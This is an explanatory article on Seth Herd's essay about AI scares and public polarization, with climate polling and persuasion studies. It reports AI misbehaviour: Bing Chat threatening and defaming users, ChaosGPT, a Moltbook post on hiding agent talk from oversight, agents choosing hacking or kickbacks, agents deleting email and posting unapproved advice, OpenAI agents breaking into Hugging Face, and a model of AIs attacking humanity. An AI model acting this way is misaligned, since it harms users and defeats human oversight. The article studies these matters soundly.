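# Seth Herd's "AI scares and changing public beliefs": the argument and how it has fared

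## What Seth Herd argued in 2023

*AI scares and changing public beliefs* is a short essay about how frightening behaviour by AI systems affects public opinion. Seth Herd, who works on AI safety, published it on 6 April 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of argument about the dangers of AI (LessWrong, 2023). Herd expected more AI systems to frighten people, and he expected this to make both the public and sceptical experts take the dangers more seriously. But he worried that researchers with little practice at talking to the public might argue so badly that the subject would split people into hostile camps, as climate change had.

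According to his profile page, Herd received his doctorate in 2006 and worked in computational cognitive neuroscience until the end of 2022, using neural network models to study how the brain sees, remembers and decides. Between 2011 and 2014 he studied the brain basis of cognitive biases for a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. He writes that he has been fascinated since then by motivated reasoning, in which thinking drifts towards the conclusion one would like to reach. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute and works on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit with those of humanity, with much of his work concerning language model agents.

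A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. On its own, a model answers a question and stops. A language model agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps and to use tools. Herd (2023) describes the usual design in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. Ordinary software repeatedly prompts the model to break the goal into subtasks, work on each one (calling other programs where that helps), judge when a subtask is done well enough, and check whether the whole effort is getting closer to the goal.

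Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. Existential risk, which Herd shortens to x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Herd argues that AGI poses such a risk because developers train AI instead of programming it, so they cannot simply write in its goals. He compares the job to training a dog to eventually run the world. He thinks an AGI with the wrong goals would compete with people, and that people would lose. He puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50%.

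An AI scare is a publicly visible episode in which an AI system's behavior frightens people, whether or not it causes any damage. Herd had a recent example in mind.

### Bing Chat and AutoGPT

Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023 (WHYY, *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, 2023). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplied the underlying technology. Journalists reported at the time that the model was GPT-3.5, but Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that it was GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March.

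Users had to join a waiting list to try the chatbot, and within days some were posting screenshots of its odder replies. One person asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool. According to Fortune (2023), Bing Chat replied that the film was not out yet. It gave the date as 12 February 2023, said this was before December 2022, and then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. The screenshots also showed it telling the user that he had "not been a good user".

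Other exchanges were less funny. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) reported that Marvin von Hagen, a German student, had got the chatbot to disclose its internal codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules. When he later asked what it knew about him, it correctly listed personal details and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". The philosopher Seth Lazar posted a recording of it writing that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, after which the messages disappeared. O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Is Bing too belligerent?*, described a conversation in which the chatbot compared a reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

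Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the product's first week, attributed the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which it said could confuse the model, and Microsoft soon capped conversations at six turns. The explanation did not quite fit the facts, since the Associated Press had received hostile replies after a handful of questions about the chatbot's past mistakes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that it was disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

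Even people who worried about existential risk were unsure how much any of this had to do with it. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that Sydney was "a warning shot", meaning a survivable incident that shows a larger danger. Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, asked whether these were the first signs of the risks he had been writing about and answered yes and no. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the collection of screenshots that Herd links to, gives two possible explanations. Microsoft and OpenAI may simply have done a poor job of the extra training that shapes a chatbot's manners, or, more worryingly, such failures may be harder to remove from larger models.

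Von Hagen felt in no personal danger, because the chatbot could do so little. But he told Time that while people had dismissed earlier warnings as too much science fiction, "Now it's part of a consumer product, more people are noticing." Herd's essay, about seven weeks later, starts from much the same observation.

On 30 March the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's models into agents. Within a week someone had given a copy the goal of destroying humanity and called it ChaosGPT. A LessWrong thread about it went up about sixteen hours before Herd's essay. Herd wrote on 9 April that ChaosGPT was too stupid to get far, but that it planned in plain English that anyone could follow, and that reading it gave him his first visceral fear of AGI. The essay itself mentions AutoGPT once, as the sort of thing that would move sceptics further.

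### The argument, step by step

Herd writes conversationally and does not number his steps. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. Companies are deploying powerful AI systems carelessly, so more AI scares will come.
2. Scares lead sceptics and the public to take the danger more seriously.
3. A scare also gives AI safety researchers a public hearing.
4. Forceful or contemptuous argument at that moment can split opinion.
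5. Most people's views on AI risk are still weak and do not follow party lines, so there is time to do better.

*Conclusion:* researchers who want to speak to the public should start practising honest persuasion now, before the next scare.

The safest part of Herd's argument was his prediction that more scares would come. He gave no dates or numbers, and ChaosGPT was already running. He called early 2023 a "wild-west era" of deployment and hoped it would end before it was too late, but he expected more alarming behaviour first.

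Herd offers much less evidence for the claim that scares change minds. He names two former sceptics, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the podcast host Russ Roberts, and acknowledges that he has not systematically reviewed public responses. Two commentators are too few to show how the public responds. Both also discuss such questions for a living, which makes them poor stand-ins for someone who saw a headline about a search engine's rude replies.

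Herd's idea about why a scare might work comes from an argument with a friend who worked in machine learning and had spent time at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their first real conversation about AI risk went badly. In a second one, Herd made himself listen and stay calm, and they found that they actually differed on timelines, their estimates of how long it would be until AGI exists. The friend thought it would take about 30 years, and maybe never happen. On that view, existential risk is a possible problem but a waste of attention today, because the solutions will become clearer as AGI gets closer and there are nearer harms to deal with. Herd's own timeline was much shorter. He suspects that this difference is a common root of disagreement between machine learning researchers and people in his own circle, and he writes that scares are reducing it.

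The idea is plausible for a system like AutoGPT, since someone who watches software set itself subtasks and work through them may well conclude that AGI is nearer than they had thought. It applies less clearly to Bing Chat, whose insults were no evidence of general intelligence. A scare can also raise concern without changing timelines. By Herd's account, Marcus still doubted that language models were really intelligent, but he became more worried because OpenAI and Microsoft had released them so hastily. The essay never separates concern that comes from shorter timelines from concern that comes from distrust of AI companies, and the two can lead to different beliefs. For example, someone who has lost trust in Microsoft may still not believe that AI could end human control of the future.

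Herd would rather not concern himself with public opinion. He had hoped to leave the matter to machine learning and safety researchers, but it increasingly looked to him as though the public would want a say. In his experience, laypeople are surprisingly easy to convince that self-aware AI with its own goals would be dangerous, while specialists in machine learning and cognitive science are surprisingly hard to convince. He still thinks the specialists matter most, because the public, quite rationally, takes its cues from them. He hopes AI scares will work partly by changing the minds of experts, who would then bring the public along.

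Herd bases his claim that forceful argument is dangerous mainly on the history of climate change, where by his account half the public grew more sceptical as the evidence mounted. He also draws on his own experience: experts who answered him with little more than "that's ridiculous" often provoked him into talking as though he thought they were idiots, with results he calls predictably terrible.

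Herd cites no polling for his last premise, that opinion was still soft, and he limits it to the general public. He believed that polarization, the sorting of opinion into opposed camps, had already begun among intellectuals and would have to be reversed. He ends by saying that his community's efforts so far looked as if they might produce more of it. Soft opinion is less reassuring than the premise first suggests, since people who hold a view weakly can be lost as easily as won. Herd seems to see this, and he treats the period before beliefs harden as time to act.

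Herd's advice holds even if he was wrong about what scares do, because it depends mainly on his other premises. Without any further scares, the public would still have formed some view of AI, contempt would still have put people off, and researchers would still have had reason to learn to speak better. Scares matter to the argument because they get the public's attention and give researchers a time by which they need to have improved.

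### What Herd claims and what readers may add

Herd opens the essay by saying he is looking forward to the next public AI scares. A few lines later he writes that he is not telling anyone to become fear-mongers, and that the point is to engage wisely when the chance comes. He had avoided the subject of persuasion until recently because it seemed dishonest to him, but he now wants methods of persuasion that preserve honesty.

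Herd is more tentative about some points than others. He describes his thoughts on how to persuade as "very vague and tentative conclusions" and admits he has no really good ideas there. He does not hedge in the same way about the need to keep AI risk from polarizing people, which he introduces as his main argument.

The largest gap in Herd's argument, which he acknowledges, is how public opinion would affect outcomes. In the essay's only footnote, he calls this a complex discussion and says that he is "not ready to offer even a guess". He assumes only that the public will believe something about AI safety, and that it is likely better if they believe something close to the truth. He does not describe how alarm would lead to a law, a treaty or a decision inside a company, and he names no measure that he would like an alarmed public to demand.

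Herd calls scares an "opportunity", by which he means a chance to talk to people who have started listening. This is compatible with the political science idea of a policy window, a short period in which an event makes new political action possible, but Herd has no theory of policy windows. He also doesn't say how large a shift in opinion he expects from a scare or how long it should last, which makes his argument hard to refute with any single poll. He offers no theory of lasting change, so a rise in concern that faded within months of an incident would not count against his argument.

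The title also emphasizes the wrong part of the essay. The scares fill the opening and return briefly at the end, but most of the rest is about how people come to reject a true belief and how those who hold it can make matters worse. Herd described the 2023 essay as "actually mostly about polarization" in a comment under his 2024 post *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, after a reader predicted that Republicans and Democrats would divide over AI.

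## Polarization, and how to persuade without causing it

Herd claims that half the public grew more sceptical of human-caused climate change as the evidence mounted, relying on a chart from Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013). The polls show a deep split, but it differs somewhat from the one he describes.

Political scientist Deborah Guber compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked Americans how much they personally worried about a list of environmental problems. She took the six problems that appeared in all three polls, including global warming, scored each answer from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal), and added up each respondent's scores for a total between 0 and 18. In 1990, a liberal Democrat's expected total was about 1 point higher than that of a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and gender. The gap grew to 2.1 points in 2000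 and 4.5 in 2010. By 2010, Democrats and Republicans were further apart on global warming than on any other national problem Gallup asked about, including health care, unemployment and illegal immigration.

Worry about global warming hardly followed party lines in 1990, and Herd says the same of AI risk in 2023. He rightly treats this as a big advantage, but in the climate case it was gone within twenty years.

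Herd's sentence is about belief rather than worry, however, and three other poll questions come closer to measuring belief. Guber quotes Gallup's figures on whether people think the effects of warming have already begun. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) covers a sudden drop in belief at the end of the 2000s. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* compares views on human causes in 2001 with those in March 2026.

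| Share who said that | Period | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the effects of warming have already begun | 1998 to 2008 | 46% to 76% | – | 47% to 41% |
| there is solid evidence of warming | April 2008 to October 2009 | 83% to 75% | 75% to 53% | 49% to 35% |
| warming is due more to human activity than to nature | 2001 to 2026 | 72% to 90% | 59% to 65% | 52% to 28% |

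Most of the widening on the first question came from Democrats, who grew more convinced, while Republicans slipped by only 6 points in ten years. The answers to Pew's question support Herd more. Republican agreement had already fallen from 62% in 2007, and Republicans and independents together make up more than half the country. But Democrats also became more doubtful, during a recession, and Guber found that worry about air and water pollution fell over the same years, so the climate debate cannot have been the whole cause. Agreement also recovered much of its loss. During Donald Trump's first term, Axios' *Growing majority believes global warming is happening* reported that 74% of the public and 52% of Republicans saw the evidence as solid.

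Herd refers to the belief that humans cause climate change, and the share of Republicans who hold it has fallen by almost half in 25 years. Independents have become slightly more likely to hold it, so the shift away was in one party, not half the public. His lesson still holds, because Republicans moved away from the evidence even as it mounted.

### Party leaders and paid doubt

Guber attributes the split to people picking up their party's position along with their information about an issue. Her explanation has little to do with how scientists argued. She divided the 2010 respondents by how well they thought they understood global warming. Democrats who claimed a good understanding worried more than other Democrats, while Republicans who claimed one worried less than other Republicans. She draws on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that the public stays fairly unideological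 as long as political leaders agree, and divides once the leaders do.

A single poll can't establish that order of events, because people who already share the party line may feel better informed. Meyer (2018), a draft study of elections for governor, provides better evidence of cause. It compares places where a Republican narrowly won with places where one narrowly lost, assuming their voters are otherwise similar. A Republican victory made Republican constituents about 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming and had no such effect on Democrats.

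Herd's essay leaves out party leaders. One reader noticed that it also leaves out the fossil-fuel companies, which had deliberately confused the public about climate change and funded think tanks to help, so the scientists' tone was at most part of the problem. The reader was unsure whether to expect the same from AI companies, since the industry was less entrenched and Google, Microsoft and Meta had other sources of income. Herd thought these were good points, and replied that an executive whose company deploys dangerous AI has a motive to believe it is safe, and can then pay for a reassuring advertising campaign without seeing it as misinformation.

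That may well be how such campaigns start, but it rather supports the objection, because safety researchers would face paid opposition even if they were polite. By late 2025, several American super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, existed to help elect legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025).

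The climate case therefore supports Herd's fear of polarization much better than it supports his view that forceful argument brings it about.

### Why evidence can fail to persuade

Herd says the reasons for the climate split are unclear, but he offers a psychological explanation. In his account, people gain socially by sharing the important beliefs of those around them, so motivated reasoning nudges their thoughts toward those beliefs. Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and recall whatever supports one's existing view, makes arguments for the group's belief come to mind more easily. "Ugh fields", LessWrong slang for the flinch away from an unpleasant thought, keep people from looking closely at evidence on the other side.

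On this account, nobody has to be stupid or dishonest, and more evidence does little for people who never examine it. The account also fits Guber's finding about understanding, because if the group is a political party, the members who follow an issue most closely will have the most arguments for the party's side. But it doesn't explain why a belief about the atmosphere became a mark of party membership in the first place. That explanation has to include the role of politicians.

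Herd doubts that the polarization owed much to the backfire effect, the supposed tendency of contrary evidence to strengthen the belief it contradicts. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea famous in 2010 with an experiment on the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion. Conservatives who read a correction were more likely to believe the claim. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested for the effect on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 participants, and found no correction that produced it.

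Herd thinks it may still occur in some situations, perhaps among people who like to think and who invent counterarguments as they read. He calls its rarity good news, because it means presenting data and arguments can work. Its rarity also means that an unconvincing argument for AI risk usually does no lasting damage unless the listener starts to see the people making it as opponents.

### Respect, patience and the 99% estimate

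Most of Herd's advice is about manners. He wants the audience to like and trust the speaker, who should show respect and empathy, not press for a quick decision, and let people think the matter through themselves later. One of his reasons is that very few people belong to a social circle that admires changing one's mind, so it is hard for them to reconsider an important belief on the spot. Another is that speakers who have thought about a subject a thousand times as much as their listeners can easily show contempt. Listeners sense the lack of respect and are unlikely to work out where it comes from.

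Herd adds that these techniques probably don't work if what you're arguing for is false, and that this seems fine to him. The first claim is optimistic, since plenty of likeable people have persuaded others of things that were untrue.

Herd argues that overstating certainty insults listeners and gives them an easy excuse to decide that the speaker is the idiot, since nobody could really be that sure. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI on LessWrong. Herd allows that Yudkowsky may be rational in saying that, under certain assumptions, humanity is doomed with 99% certainty. But he thinks a busy audience will hear the number, ignore the assumptions and dismiss Yudkowsky as a crank.

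The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a listener gives them an even chance of being true, accepts the 99% if they are true, and puts the danger at 10% if they are false. The listener's overall estimate should then be about 55% (half of 99% plus half of 10%). Someone who hears only "99%" can't do this calculation or tell that their real disagreement with Yudkowsky is over the assumptions.

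In the comments, Herd objected to the word "obvious" in Yudkowsky's list of ten "obvious" reasons why the danger from AGI is more serious than that from nuclear weapons. He thought the list was otherwise brilliant, but he read the word as a quiet accusation that anyone who disagreed was a moron. Another reader thought this was oversensitive, because Yudkowsky had not made it personal and someone who takes any refutation as an insult has already made up their mind. Herd answered that the word was typical of Yudkowsky's general attitude, which Herd's own friends outside the community tended to find insufferable. The reader is right that no wording will suit everyone, but Yudkowsky would have lost nothing by leaving out "obvious".

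Neither of them had any data. Another reader linked to a survey study by their own group on how well public communication about existential risk works. Herd had no real criticism of its methods, but he suggested extending it to check for polarization.

There is now a little evidence on how people respond to a blunt message. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes what happened to the audience's opinions. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the last 13 minutes went to the audience.

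Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. This fits Herd's impression that laypeople are easier to convince, but ten experts are far too few to settle the question.

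The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the end of the world. Their median estimate was already around 50% before the event, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they surveyed people straight after the event, when some may have felt inclined to agree with the speaker, who was also a co-author of the study. The audience also spent an hour on the reasons behind the claim, which Herd says most listeners won't do. The results are therefore little guide to how a stranger would react to seeing only the title.

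### Honesty and repetition

Two of Herd's readers warned against hiding your own side's mistakes to protect public support. One was a longtime reader of *Climate Audit*, a blog on which Steve McIntyre criticized the statistics in studies of past temperatures. This reader thought that much of the criticism was correct, and that some climate scientists refused to concede anything because right-wing media would use it against them. The reader agreed that the media would do so, but thought honesty was still the better policy, even if it lost some public support. The other reader said that people play down vaccine side effects to avoid helping the anti-vaccine movement, and that the public notices and then trusts them less than it should.

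Herd had already ruled out dishonest methods, so this is mostly a warning that his rule will be hard to keep. The climate polls can't show how much distrust of scientists mattered. In late 2009 someone leaked emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and sceptics read them as proof of manipulated data. But belief had already dropped by 14 points in Pew Research Center's interviews, which finished by 4 October, before the leak.

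Another reader thought careful argument mattered less than Herd supposed. Because people come to believe what they hear often (the illusory truth effect), this reader argued, the safety community should seek as much press coverage as it could get, and even articles that set out to debunk AI risk would help. Herd agreed that more exposure would help, but he warned that anything resembling a dirty trick could make opponents more hostile. He wrote that intellectuals who followed the subject had heard years of forceful doom arguments and had come to dislike the whole idea. He also expected that if the public became frightened and the experts did not, governments would follow the experts and pass rules that looked serious but did little.

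According to Philosophy Talk's *Say it Enough, They'll Believe It*, the illusory truth effect weakens when people learn immediately that a statement is false, which counts against the idea that debunking articles would help. Too much repetition can look like a sales pitch and lower belief. Repetition also does nothing for claims that strike people as absurd, and human extinction by computer program may be one of them.

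Climate change is also a discouraging precedent. Guber notes that 22% of Americans told Gallup in 1992 that they did not understand global warming at all, and by 2010 only 3% said so. Over those years the public heard a great deal about the subject and became more divided.

### Jobs and children, or extinction

Another of Herd's readers suggested starting with whatever a person already worries about and bringing up existential risk later. Someone who cares about minorities might first hear about biased AI systems, and someone who fears government surveillance might hear how AI could make it worse.

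Trippenbach and colleagues tested something close to this in October 2025. They used 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages and asked respondents to pick the most and least compelling, with action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Forced choices separate messages better than ratings do, because people can't give every message a high mark.

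Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among 18- to 24-year-olds it ranked only fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

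The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone changed their mind or signed anything. A theme can finish last in a forced ranking and still persuade people, and the Harvard audience was at least willing to change its views. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One badly received line about an AI therapist was enough to lower the average for mental health.

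Even if people preferred messages about jobs, that would not settle the matter for Herd, who also worries about polarization. In a 2024 comment on *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, he wrote that tying existential risk to everyday harms might seem expedient, but that he would not do it if it made polarization worse. Bias and deepfakes were already mainly liberal concerns in the United States, and he expected job losses to become one. The 2025 results give him some reason for concern, since the messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Children's safety seems a less divisive subject, and Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as a bipartisan concern.

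The approach can also damage trust. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, a DeepLearning.AI essay, accepts that job losses and harm to children deserve serious attention and that messages about them move people to act. It objects to campaigners who tell only one side of these stories to benefit their own organizations. A safety researcher who talks about jobs while privately worrying about extinction could face a similar charge, and Herd's insistence on honesty seems to require mentioning both concerns.

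### Whether attention itself divides people

A commenter in a more recent forum discussion doubted that any of this advice could prevent a partisan split. The commenter predicted that AI safety will become partisan by 2028 because it will be on more people's minds, and the American two-party system turns prominent issues into party issues whatever advocates do. The commenter recommended keeping public attention off AI for as long as possible and quietly passing useful bills with votes from both parties.

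This is awkward for Herd's argument, because an AI scare draws wide public attention to AI. It also contradicts Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to raise the issue's salience. They argue that when the public isn't paying attention, institutions and lobbyists decide the outcome, and the technology industry has the stronger lobby. Guber partly agrees with the commenter. She writes that Al Gore's climate campaign succeeded in getting attention, but that efforts to raise an issue's salience often unintentionally provoke political opposition.

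Her figures do not support the stronger claim that every prominent issue divides the parties equally. Unemployment and the economy were as prominent as any issue in March 2010, when the country was still suffering from the recession. Yet Democrats and Republicans differed less in how much they worried about them than about global warming, though they may have disagreed just as much about what to do.

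If Zaller is right, a scare doesn't have to split the public as long as party leaders respond to it in roughly the same way. Herd wants to start with experts because the public takes its cues from them. On climate change, Republicans took their cues from Republican politicians instead, so researchers who follow Herd's advice would also need to use it with politicians in both parties, preferably before either party takes a side.

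## Which events alarm people, and what alarm does to policy

In 2023 Herd named two former sceptics who had revised their views about AI in podcast conversations. Gary Marcus told Sam Harris and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that he had become more concerned about the dangers of AI. Russ Roberts, the economist who hosts *EconTalk*, had been highly sceptical in earlier interviews, but seemed to Herd "pretty much won over" after talking to the writer Erik Hoel. Herd thought this mattered because Roberts reaches an older, more conservative and less technical audience.

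Neither case shows much about scares. Herd writes in *AI scares and changing public beliefs* that Hoel explained existential risk sensibly and gently, so Roberts may have been responding more to his guest's explanation than to Bing Chat. That would support Herd's advice about persuasion, but not his premise about scares. Marcus did respond to recent events, but he was worried by the haste of OpenAI and Microsoft, which had also pushed Google to rush out its own products.

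Herd had expected agents like AutoGPT to move Marcus further, but two years later Marcus still doubted that such agents would improve quickly. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* he discussed a 2025 forecast, written as a story, in which AI systems take over AI research and then escape human control. He seriously doubted that agents could overcome the errors of the mid-2025 prototypes within six months, and recalled promises in 2023 that language models would stop making things up within months.

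His doubts about reliability now look weaker, at least for programming. Another sceptic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, wrote after the Hugging Face incident of 2026 that millions of software developers use agents every day with minimal trouble. Newport called OpenAI's experiments reckless but titled the essay *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. Like Marcus in 2023, he blamed the companies' haste without accepting that AGI was close.

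### Laypeople, experts and timelines

Herd thinks AGI timelines explain much of why specialists are harder to convince than laypeople. His friend in machine learning said people who went on about existential risk seemed like a cult that had talked itself into something ridiculous. But the friend's main reason for not worrying yet was that AGI was distant, and a convincing demonstration that it was near would remove that reason.

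One of Herd's readers suggested in 2023 that laypeople and experts disagree more about how soon a strong AI will exist than about how dangerous it would be. Herd largely agreed, replying that laypeople have no real estimate of when that will be, so a short timeline sounds credible to them. In *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, he added that specialists picture the systems they know, while the public pictures AI from fiction, which already has its own goals. He therefore expected a scare to change laypeople's sense of urgency more than their beliefs. Pollsters who asked only whether AI is dangerous could miss that change.

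Experts also resist alarm for reasons unrelated to timelines. In March 2023 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, posted an alarmed description of ChatGPT on Twitter. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that she told him every sentence was incorrect and urged him to learn how the system worked and was trained. Her reply drew more likes than any of her earlier tweets, but it angered Murphy, and she later wished she had been more polite. Unlike the experts who had dismissed Herd out of hand, Mitchell was correcting a layperson's facts, and a more capable model would not have made his description of ChatGPT more accurate.

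### Agents that think in English

In the comments under the 2023 essay, Herd first guessed that people would be frightened by watching an AI think to itself in English. He expected another media event when someone asked an agent to work out whether and how to take over the world. He also thought it might be important to build such agents while the underlying models were still too dumb to succeed.

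Herd later conceded in the same thread that things had "Decidedly not" gone this way. One reason was that agents had not worked nearly as well, or as easily, as he had expected. The other was that, as far as he knew, nobody had repeated anything like ChaosGPT by giving an agent a harmful goal and publishing its reasoning. He was disappointed but not surprised, because whoever did it might face criminal charges, especially if the agent had any chance of doing damage, which is also when he thought a demonstration would have the most effect.

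Something similar happened in early 2026, though not as a planned demonstration. Posts from Moltbook, billed as a social network for AI agents, went viral. In one, a supposed agent asked whether agents should invent a private language to avoid human oversight. Brown (2026) reported in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* that the stories of plotting had not held up under scrutiny. Herd was right that people would pay attention to an AI apparently scheming in plain English. But a person can easily fake such a post or prompt an AI to write it, and each debunked story gives people a reason to doubt the next one.

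### The comparison with COVID

By 2024 Herd instead thought people were not alarmed because they had not yet seen the kind of AI they were being warned about. He adapted this explanation from Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, which argued that warnings about AI concern powerful agents that can model the world and act on it, and that existing systems are not such agents. Herd half agreed, and applied the same reasoning to public opinion. The language models of 2024 had no lasting goals, could do little in the real world and did not think between conversations. He thought people might react very differently to a system without those limits.

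Herd's example of a fast change was COVID, when public attitudes turned within weeks in early 2020. In his account, evidence started the change and conversation sped it up, as a few people became very worried and told others, rather forcefully, to worry too. He thought AGI could produce the same chain of warnings, since only a few people need to tell their friends how creeped out they are.

The COVID comparison makes a sudden shift believable but doesn't show that one is likely. COVID cases and deaths rose daily, and everyone could catch the disease, whereas an AI scare may be a single event that happens to somebody else. The example also fits badly with Herd's 2023 advice, since forceful warnings about COVID apparently worked. And it gives little reason to expect that concern about AI would avoid polarization. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion recalled that the early mood of keeping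 each other safe collapsed once worrying about the virus became a mark of being liberal.

Herd's argument also weakens some of his own evidence. If attitudes to present AI reveal little about attitudes to AGI, then signs of public concern are no better a guide than signs of indifference. The same applies to his 2023 observation that opinion did not follow party lines.

### Incompetent agents

Herd made his fullest prediction on 7 November 2025, in *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter*. The title plays on Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's description of powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Herd now expected alarm to come from agents that were useful enough to sell but bad at their jobs.

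Herd begins with competition between businesses, which adopt agents because their rivals do and keep trying them on tasks slightly beyond what the agents can do reliably. Agents therefore go on making visible mistakes even as they improve. Some mistakes look malicious, because an agent has to choose steps towards its goal and may choose hacking, stealing or manipulation. Herd's example is an agent that offers kickbacks in a deal between businesses. Such stories go viral even when a reviewer catches the agent in time. People are also quick to see a mind behind behavior, so they come to regard agents as a strange new species living among them, and most people dislike it.

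Herd compared the result to the change in attitudes between February and March 2020. He guessed that the world would panic before it was entirely too late, and that worry would spread faster than polarization. He was less sure about the second guess, because public pressure might drive the people building AI further into denial. He also expected many details of the scenario to be wrong.

One reader asked why firms would keep using agents that failed when they could quietly withdraw them. Herd answered that an agent able to do half a job might still be worth the embarrassment, and that managers who had fired their staff would hate to admit the mistake. This is plausible for minor errors, but less so for errors that make national news, which his scenario depends on.

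A more awkward problem is that incompetence and misalignment are different. A superintelligence would not blunder like an early agent, and Herd admitted that the blunders would help his cause less if the public followed the logic closely. He expected people to stay worried even after they understood the difference, "Because they should be." He doesn't propose misleading anyone, but he is relying on a confusion that any informed critic could point out, which is in tension with his insistence on honest persuasion.

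Another reader worried that while the public laughed at clumsy agents, laboratories might already have dangerous models, perhaps under national security controls that shielded them from public pressure. Herd agreed that this was the crux and that it could make all the concern "almost useless". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on future ones months ahead. A delay of weeks would hardly affect Herd's scenario, but it could matter a great deal if progress became very fast or a company stopped releasing its best models.

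Herd thought much more money for safety research was an almost guaranteed benefit, though it might come too late to help. In September 2026 he published a post titled *Almost nobody is funded to figure out what work would solve alignment*. He evidently thought that little of any new money that had arrived was paying people to figure that out.

### Failed attacks and ignored warnings

Herd's idea resembles an earlier one by the blogger titotal, who had a more violent event in mind. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) uses "warning shots" to mean failed attacks by dangerous AIs. The title refers to a video of an online game in which one player charges in early and ruins everyone's plan.

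To show why such attacks are likely, titotal imagines a thousand hostile AIs, each guessing how many years of preparation it needs to defeat humanity. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so most are fairly accurate. But the most overconfident AI strikes first, typically after about 3.8 years, long before it is ready. With ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. The first attacker has a decent chance of being ready only when there are just three AIs.

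The number of AIs matters so much because the model assumes they make independent mistakes. Copies of one system would probably share many misjudgements, so a thousand copies might behave more like three independent AIs than a thousand. The prediction is therefore most likely to hold if there are many different AI developers.

titotal expects a strong public response, and points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of airport shoe checks, while the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades. Those are good examples of large reactions, though not necessarily of useful ones. titotal also concedes that a laughably bad attack might reassure people.

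Ihor Kendiukhov is more pessimistic in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) and human carelessness. Kendiukhov thinks institutions may ignore or play down early warnings, even deaths. The post describes how an alignment director at Meta gave an agent access to her email, then had to run to her computer to stop it deleting messages. Another agent at Meta posted bad advice without approval, and an employee who followed it temporarily exposed sensitive data to colleagues. These incidents resemble the mishaps Herd predicted, but Kendiukhov cites them as evidence that the industry is careless, not that people are becoming more concerned about AI.

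Herd replied that he hoped for "a near-miss with severe damage", which would make organizations more careful. In 2024 he had hoped that an agent might alarm people merely by wasting millions of dollars of its users' money. A few months after his reply, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* called the break-in "highly fortunate" because it exposed failures inside OpenAI while there was still a chance to respond.

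### Policy windows

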